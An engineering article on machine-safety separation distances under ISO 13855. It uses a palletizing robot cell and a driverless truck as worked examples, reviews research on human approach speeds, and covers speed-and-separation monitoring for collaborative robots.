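A scanner with a flat zone near the floor detects a person's legs, but by then they may be leaning forward with an arm stretched out. The reaching distance for this is up to 1200 mm, so a scanner in front of the cell would need 720 + 1200 = 1920 mm plus its own Z. According to Erdorf, the 2024 edition simplified this calculation by using flat-rate values. The edition also covers how deep the zone has to be, since someone could step over a narrow strip.

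The table compares the options for the cell, assuming a T of 0.45 seconds and a K × T of 720 mm.

| Safeguard at the opening | DDS (mm) | Z (mm) | S (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain detecting 14 mm, closed above and below | 0 | 0 | 720 |
| Curtain detecting 30 mm, closed above and below | 128 | 0 | 848 |
| Curtain detecting 30 mm, 2200 mm high and open above | up to 250 | 0 | up to 970 |
| Curtain detecting 55 mm, closed above and below | 388 | 0 | 1108 |
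| 3D camera device detecting 55 mm | 388 | 105 | 1213 |
| 3D camera device detecting 200 mm | 850 | 250 | 1820 |
| Scanner near the floor | up to 1200 | depends on device | up to 1920, plus Z |

A 3D detection zone has a height and a depth, so either method could apply, and DGUV allows the designer to use the smaller result. ISO 13855 mentions 3D devices but has no specific rules for positioning them. DGUV recommends a cylinder around the robot with a cone above it, a shape that fits the hazard zone well and is easy to calculate.

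The shape of a detection zone also affects how people behave. DGUV's research institute asked 20 people to do assembly work beside a virtual robot with an invisible detection zone around it. They entered a spherical zone much less often than a box-shaped one, which was larger and had protruding edges. When the box had no floor markings, they tended to enter at the edges. A warning area in front of the zone reduced the number of entries, which also varied a lot between individuals. Every unnecessary entry stops the machine, so a badly shaped zone gives people a motive to defeat the device even if its separation distance is correct.

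### Two-hand controls and gates

The same reasoning applies to safeguards that do not detect anyone. A press with a two-hand control moves only while the operator holds down two buttons, and releasing either one starts the stop. If the press takes 0.15 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2000 mm/s can cover 300 mm, so the buttons must be at least that far from the tool. The standard distinguishes between buttons that prevent the hand from encroaching on the hazard zone while still operating them and buttons that do not. Pilz notes that the formula changed in 2024, so designers should not reuse older calculations. A two-hand control protects only the person using it. The standard also excludes any control that people can move closer to the hazard without tools, such as one on a hanging cable, because they could quickly make the distance too short.

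An interlocking guard, such as a gate in the cell's fence, has to open a little before its switch reacts. A hand may fit through that gap, so the designer calculates how wide it can get. If the gate also has a lock that holds it shut until the arm has stopped, the worker cannot reach the arm while it is moving. Such a lock is often the only practical option for a machine that takes several seconds to stop, since S would otherwise be many metres.

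### When there is not enough room

If the required distance does not fit, the designer must return to an earlier step in the standard. Suppose there are only 700 mm between the arm's reach and the aisle. With the 30 mm curtain, the response time would have to fall to (700 − 128) / 1600, or about 0.36 seconds, a cut of 0.09 seconds. With a curtain that detects 14 mm, the response time could be 0.4375 seconds, a cut of just over 0.01 seconds. Running the arm slower near the opening might save that much, or the designer could restrict the arm's range so that the hazard zone ends further back.

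A designer who changes only the light curtain can recalculate the distances and continue. If the machine or the type of safeguard changes, the designer first has to reassess whether the safeguard is suitable.

### When someone is already inside

At 848 mm from the hazard zone, the curtain leaves enough space behind it for whole body access, so a worker can stand there undetected. A longer stopping time requires a greater distance to protect her as she approaches, which makes this space larger. A press that stops in 0.05 seconds and has a 14 mm curtain avoids the problem because the curtain can be 100 mm away, too close for anyone to fit behind it.

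The reset button must be out of reach of a worker inside the cell, unless a device detects her there. Whoever presses it is supposed to have checked the cell first, but if she can reach it from inside, a reset no longer shows that the cell is empty. She might press it out of habit or to make the arm move a crooked box out of her way, or she might lean on it while straightening the pallet.

The older edition required only that the reset button not be accessible from the danger zone, according to an interview in Controls, Drives & Automation. That left builders and inspectors to argue about what counted as accessible. Designers now calculate how far a person inside could reach over, through, around or under the safeguard towards the button, and place the button beyond the longest of these distances. An outstretched arm can count for 850 mm or more, so a button on the post beside the opening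 is likely to be too close.

Even if the reset button is out of reach from inside the machine, when two people go in and one comes out, the one outside can press it while the other is hidden behind a pallet. ISO 12895, the planned standard on whole-body access, has reached the final draft stage, according to ISO. IBF Solutions' *The new standard prEN ISO 12895*, an article on an earlier draft, explains that a round or square opening more than 240 mm wide counts as large enough for a person to get in. The draft also has criteria for finding blind spots inside the machine. According to a German summary of ISO's draft, the dimensions are meant to cover the 5th to the 95th percentile of the population, so a very slim person might still get through a smaller opening.

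The stacking cell needs an opening big enough for a pallet, so the designer cannot keep people out by making it smaller. The contents list of the draft includes several other measures that would suit it:

- obstacles that leave no room to stand between the curtain and the arm
- presence sensing, for example with a scanner that covers the floor inside
- two resets in sequence within a time limit, where a worker might press one button beside the blind spot and then another outside
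- a function that blocks the reset
- a warning before the arm starts, and a way out

A warning works only if people have time to react to it. A worker standing three metres from the opening needs almost two seconds to walk out at 1600 mm/s, and she first has to notice the signal and understand it.

IBF Solutions also mentions closed-circuit television as a way to detect people inside. A screen beside the reset button could show the space behind the pallet, which would help the person pressing the button if she looks at the screen and the picture is live.

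### What the standard leaves out

The distances apply to people who walk or reach. They do not cover running, jumping or falling, which the 2010 edition also left out. A worker who runs at 3000 mm/s covers the 848 mm in 0.28 seconds, and the arm may keep moving for another 0.17 seconds. A worker who trips at the opening might also reach the arm before it stops. The designer has to deal with these cases in the risk assessment. If people have a reason to run near the cell, such as a jam that holds up the whole line, removing that reason is probably more useful than adding distance.

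The standard covers people aged 14 and over. A younger child has thinner arms, so could reach further through the beams before the light curtain reacts, and might fit through a smaller gap. A curtain at the correct distance for workers may therefore not be safe for children at a family open day.

ISO 13855 also does not cover hazards that come out of the machine, such as noise, fumes and ejected material, or loads that fall under gravity. The 848 mm distance therefore does not protect against a box that drops from the gripper.

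The separation distances do not apply to devices that a designer uses only for presence sensing. ISO's 2022 draft makes the reason clearer by excluding safeguards whose only purpose is to prevent a start or restart. A scanner that checks the floor inside the cell does so while the arm is already still, so there is no stopping time to allow for. Instead, it has to cover every place where a person could be. If the designer also uses that scanner to stop a moving arm, the formula applies again.

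### What changed in 2024

The European standard EN 999 appeared in 1998, ISO's second edition followed in 2010, and ISO published the third on 21 November 2024, according to Chris Soranno of the sensor maker SICK in *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). The old formula had the same first term and one allowance, called C, for how far a person could reach in. The new edition splits C into DDS and Z, and adds the calculations for reaching under and for the reset button. It also covers single controls that people operate with one hand or foot, has longer rules for interlocking guards, and adds a separate method for moving hazards.

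The new edition also clarifies where to measure heights from. The standard measures them from the surface people stand on, but on a machine with steps or platforms it used to be unclear which surface that was. A table now identifies it from the height and width of the step.

The change that may cost owners the most affects light grids with a few widely spaced beams, which detect a whole body but not a hand. Erdorf states that the new edition limits the space between beams to 400 mm, to stop people climbing through. It also lowers the limit for the bottom beam from 300 to 200 mm and keeps the top one at 900 mm. Beams at 200 and 900 mm are 700 mm apart, so the grid needs at least one more between them. This rules out the two-beam grids that the 2010 edition allowed if the risk assessment justified them.

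Leuze sells grids with three and four beams, and SICK, by its own account, was heavily involved in many of the updates. Both companies gain from stricter rules. However, there is good evidence for the change to the bottom beam. DGUV's institute asked 43 schoolchildren aged at least 14, the youngest group the standard covers, to crawl under an invisible detection zone. At a height of 300 mm, 41 of them did so without triggering the device. At 250 mm, 30 out of 41 succeeded, and at 200 mm only one did. A smaller trial with ten adults gave similar results. Few workers would try to crawl under the beam in a normal shift, but the trials show that a height of 300 mm is no barrier to someone who wants to avoid stopping the machine.

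According to DGUV, a gap in industrial environments may exceed the 200 mm limit, up to 300 mm, if the risk assessment shows that this is adequate. Given that 41 out of 43 people got through, it is hard to see how an assessment could show this for an opening where workers have a reason to sneak in.

A manufacturer has to meet the requirements that apply when a machine goes on the market, so the new edition does not affect cells that are already sold. Employers have a continuing duty to review their risk assessments against the state of the art, and Erdorf argues that this makes the new edition relevant to them too. A European Commission decision names the 2010 edition among the listed standards that CEN has since revised, which suggests that the official list is being updated.

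The owner of the stacking cell would not have to move a curtain that stands at 848 mm and is closed above and below. The owner of an older cell should check the gap under the curtain, the position of the reset button and the arm's current stopping time. The old edition already required the stopping time check.

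## Whether people really move at the assumed speeds

The designer of the stacking cell can measure the arm's stopping time and read the curtain's resolution from its data sheet. But the approach speed has to come from ISO 13855, and 720 mm of the 848 mm safeguard distance depends on it. If people move faster than the standard assumes, the curtain is too close even if the designer has followed every step.

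### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 1.6 m/s goes back to a German experiment on stamping presses, which cut or shape sheet metal between a moving ram and a fixed die. Presses of the time could not stop in mid-stroke, so the start levers had to be far enough away that the operator's hand could not get back to the die before the ram came down. In 1935, Löbl set out to measure that distance. Garnett, Davis and colleagues describe the test in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*. Five men pushed two levers on a mock press, let go and moved a hand to a target plate, 79 times in all. Löbl divided an estimate of the distance the hand travelled by the time it took. The fastest man reached 1.58 m/s, and this figure, rounded up to 1.6, was later taken as the fastest a human hand could move.

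The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) added the figure to its rules in 1974, as 63 inches per second. Its original rule for power presses had kept operators' hands out of the die altogether, but OSHA gave way in 1973 after the metalworking industry petitioned against this. It added the hand speed to strengthen the weakened rule. The distance between the start buttons and the die had to be at least 63 inches per second multiplied by the closing time. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) used the same formula in 1982, commenting that small parts and fast operators might call for a higher speed. According to *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (Garnett, 2017), ANSI and the Robotic Industries Association later adopted the value for safeguards on robots.

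ISO based its first edition, published in 2002, on the European standard EN 999. According to that edition, its data come from industrial experience and from population groups likely to be found in Europe. DGUV traces the speeds partly to very old studies, mainly at hand-fed machines such as presses, and notes that the speeds represent normal movements, not reflexes.

The American and European rules both use 1.6 m/s, but the US rule treats it as the speed of a hand, while ISO 13855 treats it as the speed of a person walking and uses 2 m/s for hands. The origin of the 2 m/s value is harder to trace in the press research. *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations* (Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues, 1983) reviewed earlier studies, some of which suggested 1.6 to 2.5 m/s for simple reaching movements with no task attached. The ISO hand speed lies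 within that range, but this doesn't prove that it came from those studies.

### How fast hands move

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Pizatella and his colleagues worked, studied what it called the after-reach, in which an operator presses both buttons, sees that the part is crooked and reaches in to fix it while the ram is coming down. The worker who walks into the stacking cell to straighten a box acts on much the same impulse.

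In the 1983 experiment, eight male NIOSH employees fed wooden blocks into a mock press. At random moments a puff of air knocked the block out of place, and the subject had to put it back as quickly as possible. Over 320 reaches, hand speed averaged 1.32 m/s from buttons at shoulder height and 0.94 m/s from buttons at waist height. Several subjects exceeded 1.6 m/s from the higher buttons. Pizatella and colleagues attributed the difference to the hand's path, which is downward and almost straight from shoulder height but has to rise over the press bed from waist height.

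NIOSH then tested 60 machine operators, nearly all of whom worked on presses, and kept the fastest of each person's four reaches. *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* (Jensen and Stobbe, 2016) reports that 40 per cent of the operators could exceed 1.6 m/s. Among the 12 men aged 20 to 30, ten did so from the higher buttons and nine from the lower ones.

Jensen reanalysed the same data in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, counting all 240 reaches from each height, not only the fastest. The share above 1.6 m/s fell to a little over 10 per cent from shoulder height and somewhat less than 10 per cent from waist height. Both results are correct, because many people can move faster than the assumed speed but do so only some of the time. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the reaches from shoulder height exceeded even ISO's 2 m/s.

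The highest figures come from Garnett and colleagues, who filmed 60 students with motion-capture cameras. From waist height, more than 95 per cent of the students moved at 1.6 m/s or slower. From shoulder height, fewer than 10 per cent did, and about two thirds moved faster than 2 m/s.

| Who reached | What the researchers counted | Above 1.6 m/s from shoulder height | Above 1.6 m/s from waist height |
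|---|---|---|---|
| 60 machine operators (Jensen) | Every reach | Just over 10% | 5 to 10% |
| 12 male operators aged 20 to 30 (Jensen and Stobbe) | Each person's fastest of four | 83% | 75% |
| 9 male engineering students (Jensen and Stobbe) | Each person's fastest of four | 56% | 89% |
| 60 students, half of them women (Garnett and colleagues) | Each person's average of three | Over 90% | Under 5% |

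The students probably moved faster than people do at work. They practised first, reached on a count of "one-two-three-go", and knew that the padded wooden press had no moving parts. However, Garnett and colleagues removed the fastest man from each data set as a statistical outlier. The man removed from the shoulder-height test had reached 3.56 m/s. Removing outliers is normal when estimating an average, but safety distances are meant to protect unusually fast people too.

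In the NIOSH sample, women averaged 1.07 m/s and men 1.58 m/s, but only seven of its 60 subjects were women under 30. The students showed no significant difference between the sexes, so a designer has no good reason to assume a slower hand speed for machines used mostly by women.

Jensen and Stobbe also moved the buttons to eight positions at each height and found that average speed rose with distance, which matters more for light curtains than for buttons. Speed rose by roughly 0.13 m/s for every extra 100 mm from the low buttons and 0.28 m/s from the high ones. The hand starts from rest, so on a longer reach it spends more of the time near its top speed. ISO 13855 does the opposite, allowing its lower assumed speed once the distance exceeds 500 mm. This makes sense where a person has to walk to reach the machine, but less sense between 500 mm and arm's length, where they can still reach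 it without walking.

A hand is already moving when it breaks a light beam, whereas every reach from a button includes the time the hand takes to start moving. In 1983, Pizatella and colleagues called for separate measurements for light curtains. A small Japanese study from 2001, which Garnett and colleagues summarise, compared four men in their twenties with four in their fifties. Both groups exceeded 1.6 m/s when a sensor guarded the press, but only the younger men did with two-hand buttons.

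### How fast people walk

Evidence on walking is thinner. DGUV's research institute, IFA, measured walking speed in its study with the virtual robot. DGUV reports that the results confirm both 1600 mm/s for walking and 2000 mm/s for hands. IFA's own account, *Protective devices employing 3D safety zones on machines*, is more cautious. It reports that the highest speeds in each work cycle averaged slightly below 1600 mm/s, and it makes no recommendation to change the standard.

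An average just below the limit means that some peaks, perhaps many, were probably above it. A peak may last only a moment, so this doesn't show that anyone would have covered the whole separation distance too quickly. But the average is weak support for a limit that is supposed to be on the safe side. The project, finished in 2012, also tested people in a small laboratory with no lorry waiting. They generally moved fastest when tape on the floor marked the detection zone, possibly because the marking made them feel safer.

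### What an error costs in the stacking cell

If people approach faster than assumed, the required distance grows by the extra speed multiplied by the response time. With the cell's T of 0.45 seconds, every extra 100 mm/s adds 45 mm.

| Speed (mm/s) | Where the speed comes from | Distance covered in 0.45 s (mm) | S needed (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | ISO, walking | 720 | 848 |
| 2000 | ISO, hands | 900 | 1028 |
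| 2142 | Covers 95% of the operators' reaches from shoulder height | 964 | 1092 |
| 2500 | A slow jog | 1125 | 1253 |
| 2825 | Covers 95% of the students from shoulder height | 1271 | 1399 |

The rows for hands overstate the problem at 1.2 metres, because an arm can't reach that far unless the body moves too. The jogging speed is more realistic. ISO 13855 excludes running, but a worker who hurries through the opening and lunges for a falling box could briefly reach that speed.

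At 2500 mm/s she covers 405 mm more than the formula allows. Her fingertips are 128 mm past the curtain when it reacts, and they cross the remaining 720 mm in 0.29 seconds. If the electronics and brakes take their expected 0.40 seconds, the arm will need another 0.11 seconds to stop. Assuming it slows evenly from 2 m/s, it will be moving at about 0.6 m/s, with a tenth of its original energy. The blow would be much lighter than at full speed, but a heavy arm could still trap a hand against the pallet.

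A press that stops in 0.15 seconds would need only 135 mm more for the same person. Shortening the response time therefore reduces both the required distance and the effect of a wrong guess about speed. If the cell's total response time were 0.28 seconds, the curtain at 848 mm would protect even the jogger.

### The committee's defence

A note in ISO's 2024 edition calls the assumed speeds "time tested and proven in practical experience". The abstract of the 2010 edition in ANSI's web store uses the same wording. ISO adds that other kinds of approach can be faster or slower. Crawling is slower, at no more than about 0.4 m/s in DGUV's trials.

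The defence of the assumed speeds deserves some weight because factories have used light curtains at these distances for decades. If people walking normally could often reach the hazard before the machine stopped, workers would be getting hurt at correctly placed curtains, and accident insurers would be paying for it. DGUV, the German insurers' body, draws on accident findings for its guidance and still uses 1600 mm/s.

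Collisions caused by rare fast movements are hard to recognise. Suppose people enter the stacking cell 3000 times a year, one entry in 1000 is at 2500 mm/s, and the arm is close enough to hit the person on one in 50 of those fast entries. That gives one collision in about 17 years, so most owners would never see one. Across 100 such cells there would be six a year, but someone would have to connect them. An investigator can later measure the curtain's position and the stopping time, but usually cannot tell how fast the person was moving.

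Jensen cites a set of 2184 amputations reported to OSHA, 29 per cent of them from presses with two-hand controls. The figures do not separate injuries caused by fast hands from those where the buttons were too close to the hazard or someone had bypassed them. In a 1987 bulletin, NIOSH concluded from injury data that young male operators appeared to be at greater risk. This fits the finding that they have the fastest hands, but inexperience would explain the greater risk just as well. Jensen also points out that nobody knows how often operators make an after-reach.

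Experience also tests the whole distance and not the speed alone. The formula contains other allowances that can make up for a speed that is too low:

- The tolerance in T. If the arm really stops in 0.40 seconds and not 0.45, the cell's curtain protects against an approach at 1800 mm/s.
- The reaching distance. Someone who walks in with her arms at her sides breaks the beams with her body, so she has the full 848 mm to cover. Together with the unused tolerance, this protects her up to 2120 mm/s.
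- The position of the arm, which spends much of each cycle at the conveyor, away from the opening.

These allowances exist for other reasons, and a designer can't count on them. A worn brake uses up the tolerance, and an outstretched arm uses up the reaching distance. They also vary between devices. A light curtain that detects 14 mm objects has no reaching distance, so at 720 mm it leaves the least room for an error in the assumed speed to go unnoticed. In the robot example from DGUV's *3D-Schutzraum* (2026), the German original of its leaflet on cameras, walking speed accounts for a third to a half of the distance, which leaves far more room.

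This weakens the defence where the 2024 edition has cut an allowance. With a device that detects 55 mm, S in the stacking cell falls from 1570 to 1108 mm, because the new edition allows for the reach of a forearm rather than a whole arm. A person with her arms at her sides was safe at up to almost 3500 mm/s under the old rule, but is safe only up to about 2460 mm/s under the new one. The shorter reach may well be right, but decades of experience with the longer distance are little evidence that 1600 mm/s is enough with the shorter one.

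Raising the assumed speed also has practical drawbacks. The NIOSH researchers concluded that protecting every press operator would require an assumed speed of 3 m/s. On a press that closes in 0.3 seconds, this would put the buttons 900 mm from the die instead of 480 mm. Jensen objects that operators would have to lean forward on every cycle and that some could not reach the die at all. He compares the choice with fall protection, where US standards set a height below which employers need not act, although some people die in shorter falls. On that view, a committee should decide what share of movements to cover. Garnett and colleagues regard 95 per cent as the usual compromise.

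The argument about leaning is strong for presses but weak for a cell that people walk into. There, the extra distance takes up floor space and leaves more room for someone to stand unnoticed behind the curtain. Using 2000 mm/s for the stacking cell would add 180 mm to the distance, which seems acceptable if workers are often in a hurry at the opening.

### Research since 2020

No measurements published since 2020 appear to have changed what is known about how fast people move. The 2024 edition kept both assumed speeds, and DGUV's 2026 leaflet still relies on the tests that IFA finished in 2012.

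One project could lead to shorter safeguard distances. *Correction factors for standardised approach speeds on metalworking machine tools* describes laboratory tests that the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2024. The researchers accept 1.6 m/s for an average person with a clear path, and will measure how much stairs, steps and floor gratings slow people down. They argue that the present distances at these machines are too long and waste space without making anyone safer.

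A step may slow people down, and if it slowed them by a fifth, the stacking cell's curtain could move 144 mm closer to the arm. But the shorter distance would be adequate only for people who slow down at least as much as the average subject, and the project description mentions no tests of people who are hurrying.

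## How distances are set when the machine itself moves

Every distance so far runs from a safeguard to a fixed hazard zone. A fixed zone works for the stacking cell because the arm can't leave it, even while braking, so the designer only has to allow for how far the worker moves.

Suppose the owner now buys a driverless truck to carry full pallets from the cell to the loading dock. The truck can go anywhere in the aisle, so a fixed hazard zone would have to cover the whole aisle, and the truck would stop whenever anyone was in it. The practical alternative is a sensor on the truck that covers the floor ahead. After the sensor detects a person, the truck keeps moving towards her until the brakes have stopped it. The formula for a fixed machine leaves out the distance the truck covers in that time.

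A fixed light curtain has a similar problem if the machine behind it can walk. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a cell in which a legged robot and a person may approach the curtain from opposite sides, so their speeds add. The researchers limited the robot's route and speed to keep the combined speed within bounds. They did not present the resulting distance as certified, because the robot's stopping time depends on how it keeps its balance and where it is in its stride.

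When a robot arm works beside people without a fence, the designer could treat its full reach as a fixed hazard zone. This is safe, but the arm would then stop for people who are nowhere near it. ISO calls a source of harm that changes its location a dynamic hazard, and the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a separate clause on calculating distances for such hazards. The hazard can move while the machine parts stand still, as a rotating laser beam does.

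### The distance the machine travels

For a moving machine and a person who may come from any direction, Pilz gives the formula as

S = (K × T) + DDS + SM + Z

The new term, SM, is the distance the hazard travels from when the sensor reacts until the machine stops. The other terms are the same as for a fixed machine.

SM follows from basic mechanics if acceleration and braking are constant. Let v0 be the machine's speed when the sensor reacts, a its acceleration at that moment, and d its braking rate. The total time T is the control system's reaction time, tSRP/CS, plus the braking time that then follows, tm.

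1. While the control system reacts, the machine may still be speeding up. It travels v0 × tSRP/CS + (a/2) × tSRP/CS².
2. Its speed when braking starts is v0 + a × tSRP/CS.
3. During braking, it travels (v0 + a × tSRP/CS) × tm − (d/2) × tm².

Adding the two distances gives

SM = v0 × T + (a/2) × tSRP/CS² + a × tSRP/CS × tm − (d/2) × tm²

The version on the Pilz page lacks the term a × tSRP/CS × tm, which accounts for the speed the machine gains during the reaction time and still has when it starts to brake. Omitting the term would be correct only if the machine lost that extra speed the instant the brakes engaged, which is impossible.

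The two versions give the same distance for a machine at constant speed, but not for one that is accelerating. Suppose the truck is travelling at 1000 mm/s and accelerating at 2000 mm/s² when the sensor reacts. It takes 0.1 seconds to respond, during which it reaches 1200 mm/s, and then brakes at 2000 mm/s² for 0.6 seconds, travelling 470 mm in total. The shorter formula gives 350 mm because it ignores the acceleration.

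A copying error is the most likely explanation. The English page also calls the braking rate a "potential delay", apparently a mistranslation of the German *Verzögerung*, which can mean either delay or deceleration. But the standard itself may print the shorter formula. A designer should compare the page with clause 6.2 of the standard. Even if they match, the designer should use the longer formula for a machine that can accelerate, since it never gives a smaller distance.

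### A worked example

If the truck is moving at a constant 1000 mm/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2000 mm/s², it stops after another 0.5 seconds, so T is 0.6 seconds. The truck travels 100 mm while it reacts and 250 mm while it brakes, so SM is 350 mm. In those 0.6 seconds, a person walking at 1600 mm/s covers 960 mm. S is therefore 1310 mm plus DDS and Z.

The supplements can be large. If a scanner near the floor needed the full 1200 mm for an outstretched arm, the truck would have to detect people more than 2.5 metres away.

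Speed has a large effect, as the next table shows for a truck with the same reaction time and brakes.

| Truck speed (mm/s) | T (s) | Person walks (mm) | Truck travels (mm) | S before supplements (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.35 | 560 | 113 | 673 |
| 1000 | 0.60 | 960 | 350 | 1310 |
| 1500 | 0.85 | 1360 | 713 | 2073 |
| 2000 | 1.10 | 1760 | 1200 | 2960 |

At all four speeds, the person covers more ground than the truck, so a designer who counts only the truck's stopping distance would leave out most of S. Better brakes shorten both the truck's travel and how long the person keeps walking before it stops. But a truck carrying a stack of boxes can't brake very hard without losing some of them.

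Braking also changes from day to day. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) calculates the required distance for a robot whose reaction time has grown by 60 milliseconds, whose braking has fallen to 1200 mm/s², and whose allowance for sensor error has grown by 100 mm. The distance rises by 956 mm to about 2.86 m, and the weaker braking accounts for 700 mm of the increase. A robot that keeps two metres from people would then be 0.86 m too close. The figures fit a machine with the same speed and brakes as the truck in the example.

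This is a calculation, not a measurement, but the causes it lists are ordinary, and the truck encounters all of them, such as wear, a heavier load, a different floor surface or a dirty sensor. Its designer can either set the distance for the heaviest load on the worst floor or have the truck recalculate it as conditions change. Recalculating saves space only if the truck can reliably estimate its current braking performance.

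### Known and unknown directions of approach

The formula above is for people who may approach from any direction. It assumes the worst case, in which the person and the machine move straight toward each other, so the distances they travel add up. This assumption suits a truck in an open aisle.

If barriers force people to approach from a particular direction, the designer can take the angle into account. After the reaction and braking times, the machine has moved by SM in its direction and the person by SP, which is K × T, in hers. The law of cosines gives the starting distance at which they would just meet:

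SA² = SM² + SP² − 2 × SM × SP × cos(θ)

θ is the angle between the two directions of travel, and S is SA + DDS + Z. For the truck at 1000 mm/s, SA is 1310 mm if the truck and the person meet head-on, 1022 mm if the person crosses at a right angle, and 610 mm if the person approaches from behind, walking in the same direction as the truck.

In the right-angle case, the person starts 350 mm ahead of the truck and 960 mm to the side. A detection zone only as wide as the truck would detect her too late, however far ahead it extended.

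The shorter distances hold only if people can't change direction. A wall or railing ensures this, except where a gap lets people through. A line painted on the floor does not, because someone walking past the truck may turn towards it to check a label.

Designers who use the German edition need the corrected formula for this case, which DIN (2025) published in a warning notice on 21 October 2025. The notice also replaced the title of a table on reaching under a safeguard. According to the notice, the error "can have negative implications" and users are responsible for taking it into account. Spreadsheets and configuration programs that contain the old formula also need to be corrected.

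### Slowing down as a person approaches

The separation distance S decreases as the machine slows, so a machine that slows down in time can keep working closer to people. ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control. The machine maintains the separation distance by changing its speed, its path or both, depending on where the sensors detect parts of a person's body.

The ISO (2022) draft called the method speed and separation monitoring, the older name that most robot researchers still use. The definition published in 2024 describes the method as a safety function, which the draft did not. Designers can therefore no longer treat only the final stop as safety-related. The sensors that locate the person, the software that works out the permitted speed and the drives that enforce it must all be reliable enough for a safety function.

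The method entered robot practice through ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 on robots that share a workspace with people. It defines a protective separation distance as the sum of six parts, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists. They correspond closely to the terms of ISO 13855:

| Part of the distance in ISO/TS 15066 | Matching term in ISO 13855 |
|---|---|
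| Person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | K × T |
| Robot's movement while it reacts | SM |
| Robot's movement while it brakes | SM |
| How far a body part can intrude before detection | DDS |
| Error in the person's position | Z |
| Error in the robot's position | Z |

ISO/TS 15066 uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s unless the system monitors the person's speed. Monitoring allows a shorter distance when the person is standing still or walking away, but it also makes safety depend on measuring their speed correctly.

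ISO has since moved the method into its main robot standard. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporates part of ISO/TS 15066. For a robot cell built to the new edition, the speed and separation rules in ISO 10218-2 therefore take precedence over those in ISO 13855.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the new ISO 10218-1 excludes applications involving mobile platforms. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022), for a planning tool that calculates ISO/TS 15066 distances, also rules out mobile platforms and arms mounted on them. The pallet truck comes under a different type-C standard, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks. That standard is under revision, and DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) is the German edition of the draft, published in June.

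### From distance to speed

The formulas above give a distance for a known speed. A robot controller needs the reverse, the highest safe speed at the distance it has just measured. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for this, found by solving the distance formula for the robot's speed. The paper's experiments used a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², a person approaching at 1.6 m/s and a fixed allowance of 0.25 m. Those values produce the following limits.

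| Distance to the nearest person (m) | Highest speed towards that person (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 1.50 | 1.02 |
| 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 2.87 | 2.00 |

If the stacking arm had these brakes and no fence, it could run at its full 2 m/s only while everyone was at least 2.87 m away. The limit applies to movement towards a person, so an arm swinging away from them does not need to brake. However, the arm's elbow might be moving towards the person while its gripper moves away, so the controller has to check several points on the arm against several points on the body.

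Many systems use a simpler method with three zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes them as green for full speed, yellow for reduced speed and red for a stop. With the values above and a reduced speed of 1 m/s, the green zone would begin at 2.87 m and the red zone would end at 1.48 m. An arm that adjusts its speed continuously could keep moving slowly between 1.48 and 0.49 m, a range in which a three-zone arm would have to stop.

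A compromise is to raise the arm's speed linearly with distance, from zero at an inner boundary to full speed at an outer one. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, found such a ramp in the two factory cells they studied, and considered it easier for a safety assessor to understand than more elaborate rules. If both ends of the line meet the limits in the table, every point between them does too, because the speed the formula permits rises steeply at first and then more gently. The loss of speed is modest. At 1.5 m, the ramp would allow the arm 0.85 m/s where the formula permits 1.02 m/s.

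Finer control depends more on locating people precisely. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses deep learning to locate parts of the body and lets the robot speed up when all of them are far enough away. A later section discusses whether learned detection is reliable enough for this.

### Sensor delay and position error

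Each millisecond of delay increases the required distance by the distance the person and the machine together cover in that time, which is 2.6 mm for the truck at 1000 mm/s. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can add up to 33 milliseconds, or 87 mm, before any software processes the picture.

Published distances can look short because they leave out such delays. The 2021 survey of proximity sensors calculates a distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common collaborative robot arm, moving at 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and stopping within 100 milliseconds and 50 mm. That figure excludes the error in the person's position and the intrusion distance. The 4 milliseconds cover only two cycles of the robot's controller. With the 150-millisecond reaction time that Parma and colleagues use, the distance would grow by about 0.96 m.

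The example's stopping time and distance are also hard to reconcile with its speed. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, five times the 50 mm in the example, which would fit an arm moving at 1 m/s. A designer who copies figures from a data sheet should check that they all apply to the same stop.

Assumptions about people can shorten the distance just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) tested an arm whose controller imitates springs and dampers that push it away from people's hands. Participants rested and re-entered the workspace at least four times, and the researchers recorded how long the arm spent closer than the required distance. They called this distance conservative, but calculated it with a human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace was small. A hand moving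 at that speed covers 184 mm in the 0.23 seconds the arm needs to react and stop. At the 2 m/s that ISO 13855 uses for hands, it covers 460 mm. The recorded times would therefore be longer at the standard's speed, and the experiments reported in the previous section give no reason to expect hands to move more slowly in a small space.

### How much output the distance costs

*On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) says that safety stops and slowdowns are a major reason why it is hard to predict how long a robot takes per part. A planner can calculate a robot's movements from its speed and acceleration, but not how often someone will walk past and slow it down. The researchers trained a neural network on production data to predict these slowdowns. The network is a planning tool and has no protective function.

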